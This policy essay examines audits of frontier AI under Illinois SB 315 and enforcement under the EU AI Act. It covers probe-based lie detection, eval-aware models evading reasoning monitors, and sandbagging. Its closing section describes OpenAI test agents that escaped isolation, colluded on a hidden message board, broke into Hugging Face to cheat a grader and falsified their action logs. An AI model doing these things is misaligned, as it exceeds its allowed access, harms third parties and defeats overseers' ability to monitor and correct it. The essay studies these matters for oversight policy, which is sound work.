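If the auditor finds that the company broke its own framework, only the attorney general can sue under the act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The company may keep training, using and selling the model in the meantime. It also doesn't have to wait for the audit before releasing a model.

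From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the earliest check in any of the state laws, since it applies to development as well as release. The requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a company can file one even if its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

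### Who may act as auditor

SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but creates no license for them. Other states have begun working on licensing. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarizes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027. As the group describes them, these laws address who may audit but don't require anyone to be audited.

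There are few candidates to carry out these audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which describes how such audits could work, estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that real enforcement is impossible if the only people able to audit these systems work for the companies that build them.

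For a law like Illinois's, the shortage of auditors looks manageable. If six developers each needed a team of ten for three months, the audits would take 15 person-years of work. Brundage and colleagues think the field could cover the less demanding kinds of audit if it drew on university researchers and large professional firms, but could not immediately supply the most demanding kind to everyone. The shortage would therefore matter most for the systems that need the closest examination.

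### How an audit would work

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep but secure access to information that developers don't publish. Several of them work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal. The group acknowledges how far current practice falls short of it. The following steps roughly combine their proposals with their account of current assessments.

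1. The auditor and the company sign a contract that fixes which risks and systems the audit covers. Much can go wrong here. A company keeps many versions of its models, and an auditor who examines only the public product can reach a correct verdict on it while missing an internal research model with far wider permissions.
2. The company gives access through secure channels, such as monitored laptops or a room on its premises. The auditor keeps some tests private, so that the company can't train its model on them.
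3. The auditor runs those tests, ideally on versions with and without the usual safeguards, and repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the results hold up.
4. The auditor compares paper with practice. If the release checklist calls for a sign-off, did somebody sign, and on what evidence? Staff from different teams describe how decisions really get made.
5. The auditor confirms that the model under examination is the one in service. A new tool, a looser filter or a different instruction to the model can change its behavior without any further training.
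6. The company reads a draft, corrects factual errors and may fix problems before publication. The final report states its scope, its conclusions and how much confidence they deserve.

The last of these matters because two audits with the same conclusion can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are rough.

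| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | Estimated cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across teams | $1 million or more | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
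| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; any person or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 only the first level was in use. One of the earliest examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own Claude models. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but it required better ways to protect trade secrets. The third level looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

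SB 315 doesn't specify an audit level. An auditor could probably meet its terms by reading documents and interviewing staff, which would fall around the first two rows of the table. The fines give a company little reason to choose a more thorough audit, because a level 2 audit costs about as much as the largest fine for a company's first skipped audit.

### Access, data and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors deep access to their models, since it could expose trade secrets. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, three METR researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which gives these details, examines how much such limits hinder an auditor and whether more data or computing power could make up for them.

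Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, using small neural networks called probes as the auditors. They varied each probe's depth of access to a target model, its number of queries and its size, with size representing the auditor's computing power. They trained probes with many combinations of the three to see which combinations did equally well.

In the first, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes) treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 such classifiers. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in a model's answers, so anybody who collects enough of them can measure it.

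The second audit tested whether a probe could catch a developer who sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A probe given only the model's final decision scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it made. Access to the raw number behind the decision added 0.08 on average. Access to two of the model's three internal layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, added another 0.06 and 0.05.

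The third audit is the most relevant to the problem of control. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to distinguish lies from honest replies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer, it reached 0.98. Access to more layers barely improved the score.

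The researchers trained the probes on replies in which the model had been told to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For two of the models, the score on one kind of lie fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes were fitted too closely to the lies in the training data.

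Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together, and should fit them to the purpose of the audit. This is encouraging for ordinary compliance audits, since a company might keep its model's internals private and offer more queries instead. It is less encouraging for audits of whether a system would accept correction, because the auditor does not know in advance what kind of deception to look for, if any, and the experiment suggests that a detector can be nearly perfect on familiar lies and poor on new ones. The researchers used small probes and openly available models, and better methods may do better with the same access. But an auditor at a frontier company would face a more capable system and have less freedom to experiment than the researchers had.

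### The auditor's client

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing. The usual cautionary example is Enron, an American energy company whose accounts were fraudulent. Brundage and colleagues report that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Transparency Coalition is more hopeful, arguing that because Andersen collapsed as a result, auditors know a single fraud can destroy them. That threat is real, but it did not stop Andersen, and investors had already lost their money when the firm collapsed.

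SB 315 deals with part of the problem. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Research on financial audits suggests that requiring a signature improves their quality. But an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to please the developer. In other industries, regulators worry when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17 percent from each, and there are hardly more than six frontier developers.

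Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but say there is limited evidence on how well these arrangements work. They also want an official body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their credentials for bad work. California's registry might become such a body. Until then, a developer with a hard-to-certify system can try to avoid delay by looking for a less demanding auditor. If one is easy to find, the audit delays conscientious companies more than dangerous systems.

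Publishing audit reports could discourage lenient ones, because outsiders could judge them. Publication is also the part of auditing that companies have resisted. In October 2026 Reuters reported that a fight over what to make public lay behind the industry's call for independent reviews. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a description of how to defeat their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, and having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. METR has done something similar by reading an unredacted company document and stating publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Illinois leaves the redactions to the company and requires no such confirmation, so readers of the published version may be unable to tell whether a redaction was justified.

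### Yearly audits and embedded evaluators

Frontier models change much more often than once a year. Suppose an auditor signs a report in March 2028. The company starts using a new model for its own research in April, releases it in July, and by December has used it to help build the model's successor. The next audit, in the spring of 2029, would review these decisions too late for anyone to reverse them.

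Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they would time each check by how fast its subject changes. They would review a company's management and safety culture every six or twelve months, conduct a separate review for each major training run or release, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behavior continuously. The Illinois audit provides the yearly review of management and safety culture.

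An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside the developer, with access like an employee's, and could follow a model from training onward. In the example above, the evaluator would know about the new model in April and might have seen worrying test results in February. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. In December, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

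A legal duty would matter because a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. That same September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Embedding evaluators in a company also has drawbacks. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a small group of embedded evaluators has deep access, and at the other, a large body of outside auditors has less access but more independence. An evaluator who works alongside the developers for two years may come to see the risks as they do. The evaluator also depends on the company's cooperation every day, whereas a yearly auditor needs it for a few months. It would help to rotate evaluators, pay them from outside the company and let them report directly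 to a regulator. Level 3 in the table already comes close to this design, since its auditors review major decisions as they happen and are paid by someone other than the company.

Embedding evaluators solves the timing problem but does not by itself delay development. An evaluator who sees the February results can warn the company's managers, and perhaps the state. But the company may continue using the system internally despite the warning, unless the law lets the evaluator or an official pause that use while they investigate.

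### What a passed test is worth

A company might mislead its auditor, and so might an AI system that could resist control. Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming "eval-aware", meaning they can often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues reported this of large language models in 2025, and it has since become more common. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

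A model may detect that a scenario looks artificial and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise. But from good behavior alone, an auditor can't tell whether the model behaved well because it detected the test or would have done so anyway.

Some invented numbers show how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10 percent chance that a system would resist correction if it could get away with it. The test catches nine out of ten such systems if they don't recognize it as a test, and systems that accept correction always pass. If the system passes, the auditor can lower that estimate to about 1 percent. But if a resistant system would recognize nine tests in ten and behave well in those, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 percent.

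Twenty passes would bring it below 2 percent if the system's chances of recognizing each test were independent, but they probably aren't. A system that recognizes one artificial office or fake email account will probably recognize the next one built in the same style, so the auditor could run hundreds of tests and learn little more than from the first.

Auditors can try to get around this by making tests more realistic, studying records of real use, or examining a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. They can also look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task to appear less capable. Brundage and colleagues include checks for sandbagging from level 2 upward. These methods need the deep access that companies are most reluctant to give, and Goyal and colleagues' results on unfamiliar lies are a reason not to rely too heavily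 on internal signals.

If a model disables its monitoring software in a trial, the auditor has found a real problem, even if the model detected that it was being tested. Testing can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a system is hard to control than that it is controllable.

### Could an honest auditor certify such a system?

With today's weaker systems, an auditor can avoid assessing a system's goals by showing that it can't do much harm. If a model can't work alone for more than a few minutes, copy itself or write working attack software, it can't defeat its overseers even if it tries. An auditor could certify this after a few weeks of tests, if reasonably confident that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging").

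This argument fails as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, though with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. With a system that capable, the auditor has to rely on the barriers around it or on the system accepting correction. The auditor can inspect the barriers by checking who can switch the system off, which computers it can reach, and what the monitors record. But barriers that contain today's model may not contain next year's, and an uncontrollable system is by definition one that gets past nearly all of them.

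Willingness is even harder to audit. Brundage and colleagues designed their higher levels of assurance mainly to rule out deception by the company. Even a level 3 audit, with years of full access, leaves open the possibility of "unknown weaknesses in state-of-the-art alignment techniques", the methods meant to give a model the goals its developers intend. An auditor can confirm that a company carefully followed the best available method, but nobody can yet confirm that the method worked on a system capable of hiding its failure.

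An honest auditor could certify that a company had followed its procedures, and might certify that particular barriers had withstood particular attacks. But the auditor could not certify that a highly capable system would accept correction when it mattered, and the most accurate finding on that question would be that the evidence was inconclusive.

If the law required a certificate of control before release or internal use, highly capable systems would face a long delay, while a translation program would get through in weeks. This is much as supporters of the selectivity premise imagine. But the rule would sort systems by capability more than by controllability. If two agents were equally capable but only one would accept correction, the auditor couldn't tell them apart, and both would wait equally long. Supporters may find that acceptable, and the delay might push developers toward systems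 that outsiders can understand more easily, but the safer agent's developer and customers would have reason to complain.

SB 315 creates no such wait, and a company with a modest framework can pass its audit whatever its model is like. The audit is weakly selective, because many frameworks require more tests and safeguards as a model's capabilities grow, which gives the auditor more to check. But the company sets those requirements itself, as it does under SB 53, and can revise them before the audit.

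Like disclosure, an audit could speed AI up by reassuring customers. Brundage and colleagues list more confident investment and deployment among the main benefits of auditing. They want every report to state its level of assurance and what it left out, so that a clean report doesn't reassure people more than it should. They also propose that auditors draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Applying the same principle to the model would make Illinois's audit more selective without giving anyone a new power. The auditor would have to state in the public summary whether the evidence showed that people could still correct the system, and to count an unclear answer as a failure.

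## The European Union's duties for large models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the Union's executive body, to order a frontier model off the European market and fine a developer that refuses. California and Illinois, by contrast, let a company keep selling a model whatever its reports and audits reveal. The Act is therefore a good test of the compliance premise, that developers obey a rule or someone can make them.

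### Which models the duties cover

The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes guidelines under which a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act presumes that a model above that figure matches the most advanced ones and so carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm on a scale that affects the whole Union. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as carrying systemic risk if it is just as capable.

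A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. California requires no such notice. Suppose a company plans a 90-day run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady pace. The run passes the threshold on day 10, but the company knew this from its own plan, so the two weeks arguably began before training did. The notice doesn't stop the run, but it makes officials aware of it.

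The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests and should be exempt from the heavier duties, but those duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which SB 53 doesn't do. A developer that is unsure about a large model's abilities, as OpenAI was about GPT-5.3-Codex, stays under the European duties. Because the exemption depends mainly on capability, a powerful model would normally remain covered even if it reliably accepted correction.

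### What the developer must do

The Act puts four further duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out.

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model and not only from selling or using it.
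- It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, computing power and energy use. The AI Office can ask for this documentation, but the public sees only a summary of the training data.

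Article 55 is too general for an engineer to follow, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code with the details. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each company should write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and test its models against those limits. It then sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to von Wendt's definition of an uncontrollable system.

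A company that signs also promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Suppose its framework allows a model to disable its monitoring software in at most one trial in a thousand, and a half-trained model does so in one trial in two hundred. The company would then have to stop, or add safeguards before continuing. Because this commitment could hold up training, it supports the delay argument much better than anything in SB 53 does.

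The company still chooses the limit and makes the judgment, and it can revise its framework. But a European official, unlike a Californian one, can ask why the company chose a limit of one in a thousand and can object if it later switches to one in a hundred.

### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

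Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it meets the same duties in some other adequate way. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, such companies can also expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

Signing the Code may have required fairly little new work from companies. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared a late draft of the Code with the companies' own safety policies and model reports. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies. A passage in a policy doesn't prove that a company follows it, but the overlap suggests that much of the Code describes work the leading developers already said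 they did. As in California, such rules do little to slow development.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission's powers form a sequence, though it need not use every step.

1. The AI Office talks to the developer. The European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and the formal powers as something to use when they are not enough.
2. The Commission can formally request documents and information. A company that ignores the request, or sends an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine.
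3. If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of 60 independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint outside experts and to request access to the model, including source code.
4. The Commission can then require changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may tell a developer to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers a remedy during talks, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

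The Act calls the last step a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to withholding information or access. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Christoph estimates the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the Union's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

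These powers are weaker than those in drug approval, because a frontier model may stay on sale until the Commission finds a reason to object, even if officials are slow or unsure. The power to withdraw a model concerns the market, and Article 93 does not mention halting a training run or stopping the developer's own researchers from using a model, although the Commission could perhaps demand closer monitoring of these activities to reduce risk.

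### The first four months of enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish companies that breached their duties. It promised to treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith, and to work with them so that their models could reach the European market "without delay". The Office oversaw the strictest frontier rules then in force, but it was explicitly trying not to slow companies down.

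The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies would keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators and how they used the evaluators' advice. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

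The Commission took a sharper tone with AI companies in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to get their models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" those models. The Union's cybersecurity agency had by then begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission had also confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, though Regnier would not say when it arrived.

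At that point the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that both had received one after their AI agents broke into outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office acted because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. By early December the Commission had announced no fine, withdrawal or recall under these powers.

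### Do the companies comply?

The record on premise 3 is mixed. Most leading developers signed the Code and talk to the AI Office. But a year after the duty to publish a summary of their training data began, many had published only a thin one or none. This is one of the easiest duties for outsiders to check, so the poor compliance gives little reason for confidence about safety tests that outsiders can't see. However, a detailed summary can help a copyright holder to sue, which gives companies an unusual reason to be vague. They have less to lose by testing for loss of control, unless a test finds a serious problem.

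Whether the Commission can enforce these duties depends partly on how many staff it has. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the evaluation unit. A round of audits like the one imagined for Illinois would take 15 person-years, or almost five months of the whole safety team's time. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

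Enforcement also depends on the Commission's willingness to act under political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. A recall would presumably also draw complaints from European businesses that had built products on the model. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, the nearest precedent. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of that law taking effect, but the early cases produced no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations still changed how companies behaved. However, a frontier developer can build and release a successor model within a year.

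The evidence so far shows that the Commission can get companies to answer questions, but not that it can get a company to hold back a model the company wants to use. The argument that these rules could delay uncontrollable systems depends on that second kind of compliance.

### Models that have not been released

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Lawyers disagree, and the Act's text offers some support for both readings.

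The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. That definition alone would exempt a new model that had never left the laboratory, but Article 55 covers risks from development. Recital 97, an introductory passage, also guides how courts read the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under this recital, a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal work does not cover models with systemic risk.

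The Act applies to the Union's market, so a developer that uses an unreleased model only in San Francisco could argue that the model isn't on that market. That argument would be weaker if the developer had already told the AI Office that it planned to sell the model in Europe, and weaker still if the escaped agent ran on a version already for sale there.

This makes the Act better than California's law on timing, though by less than it first appears. Companies must give notice before or during training, and signatories promise to assess risk as they develop a model. But the Commission's strongest power clearly applies only once a company offers the model to Europeans, and a system that resisted control might do damage months before then.

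### What the simplification package postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, to simplify its digital rules. The package left the schedule for frontier models' duties unchanged but postponed the part of the Act on "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps an employer choose whom to hire. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most of these systems, and August 2, 2028 for those inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

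The delay also eased the pressure on officials, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Christoph notes that the same package gave the AI Office more work by making it supervise many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

The postponement matters to a stricter version of the delay argument, because the high-risk rules contain the Act's main requirements on making AI understandable.

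### Would explainability rules outlaw neural networks?

Some people hope that transparency rules will do more than require paperwork. They reason that if the law required an AI system's decisions to be explainable, nobody could lawfully build an opaque system, and that the most dangerous systems are all opaque. The LessWrong proposal that new systems be "reasonably interpretable" was a milder version of this idea.

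Frontier models are opaque. When one recommends refusing a loan, its answer comes from billions of multiplications, and no single number in the model stands for "missed two payments". Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a model, but they can't yet trace most answers through the whole calculation. They can also ask the model for its reasons, but those may not be what produced the answer. A law that required a complete and accurate explanation of every decision would therefore stop frontier AI.

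Such a law would cause an enormous delay, but it would fail the selectivity premise because it would also ban harmless systems. The neural networks that translate text, filter spam and recognize faces in photographs are opaque too. A legislature could limit the demand to very capable models, but then the compute threshold or a test of capability, rather than the demand itself, would separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

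The actual Act requires much less. Three of its articles come closest, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions that cover, for instance, how accurate the system is and when it tends to fail. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so the drafters evidently expected some systems to offer little of it.

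Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must understand what it can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override its output or stop it. These duties are relevant to control, but a hospital, for example, can meet them with training, a second opinion and an off switch, without anyone knowing how the network reached its conclusion.

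Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that seriously affects them relied on one of the listed high-risk systems. For example, a bank that uses such a system and refuses someone a loan must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. It might answer that the system scored the application at 38 out of 100, that the bank usually requires 50, that low income and two missed payments counted most, and that a loan officer reviewed the case and agreed. The applicant can then dispute the missed payments, without anyone having to explain how the network works.

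The duty falls on the bank, not on the company that trained the underlying model. An AI agent that writes training code for its own successor usually makes no decision about a loan, a job or an exam, so none of these three articles would normally apply to it. The documentation that developers covered by Article 55 keep for the AI Office describes how they built and tested a model, but doesn't explain why the model took a particular action.

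A more realistic rule, which the Act does not contain, might permit an action only if it can be explained. For example, a developer could let an agent change the company's training code only if its reviewers could understand each change. That would slow the work most where the agent's output was hardest to follow, and it would not affect the translation program.

### Products that reached Europe late

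Europeans sometimes wait longer for AI products, and people on both sides cite this as proof that regulation slows AI down. Three well-known cases show what the delays involved.

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023, and in some 180 countries in May, but not in the European Union. When it planned to launch there in June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that it had not received a detailed briefing or Google's assessment of the risks to personal data. Google postponed the launch and brought Bard to the Union on July 13, with more information and more controls for users. The stated reason for the delay is credible because the regulator gave it too. A missing document therefore seems to have delayed the launch by about a month. The argument that transparency rules could slow AI development relies on this kind of delay, though the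 document in this case concerned privacy.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, from European customers. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can require large platforms to work with rivals' products, and said that compliance might endanger users' privacy and security. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones around the start of April 2025. Mac users in Europe could have them in October, which fits Apple's explanation, because the law's platform rules covered the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac. But Apple was also fighting the law, and Margrethe Vestager, then the Union's competition chief, took the announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors. The European iPhone release also coincided with support for French, German, Italian and Spanish,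 so some of the delay might have happened anyway.

Meta went further, telling Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the Union because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was data protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training, not the AI Act. When Meta published the models that September, its license excluded people and companies based in the Union, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta's claim of unpredictability is hard to check, and the company had an obvious interest in making European rules look burdensome.

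None of these delays came from the duties on systemic risk, which took effect only in August 2025. Some gaps in availability also originate outside the EU. Cornelißen recalls that US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how fast a model can become unavailable.

In all three cases the company had already built the product, and people elsewhere were using it or soon would be. A developer might finish training a model in March, let its researchers use it from April, and release it to American customers in June and to Europeans in October. If the researchers began training its successor in July, the four-month delay in Europe would not delay the successor. An uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous to Europeans if it escaped from a computer in Texas before its European release.

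The same problem limits a recall. The Commission could recall a model from every customer in the Union, but its developer could still sell it in the United States and use it for research.

European rules could still slow development in two ways. If a developer prefers to launch everywhere on the same day, it has to wait for the slowest regulator, and users everywhere get the safeguards it built for Europe. Or it may lose so much European revenue that it has less to spend on the next training run. Both effects are stronger the more a company depends on the European market, and a developer that mainly wanted to use its model to build the next one would depend on that market least.

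## The Hugging Face break-in: reports and lawsuits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applies at release could not have prevented the break-in. Reporting duties and lawsuits might do better, because officials can learn about an unreleased model from a report, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful at every stage.

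### What the agents did

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

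The agents found a place on OpenAI's network where they could leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The group ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

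The agents did all this to cheat on the test. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had never built the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion by itself, and announced it on July 16. Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. OpenAI could have known much earlier, because one of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early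 July didn't realize what was happening.

METR's report is the best outside evidence on the agents' behavior, but it covers little of OpenAI's own conduct. The agreed scope left out the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network and the company's response, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges considering, while editing the report, whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators back.

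### Were the agents uncontrollable?

The agents did some of what von Wendt's definition requires. They got past barriers OpenAI had tested, and when the company rebuilt the service that held their first message board, they soon set up another. They also tampered with the records of their actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it appear in places that it had run a different command.

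But the agents didn't defeat nearly all attempts to stop them. Hugging Face removed them from its servers, and OpenAI ended the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the prototype. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent resisting shutdown. The agents were free for several days mostly because nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop them. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It says the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Because the monitoring wasn't running, the incident doesn't show whether the agents could have evaded it.

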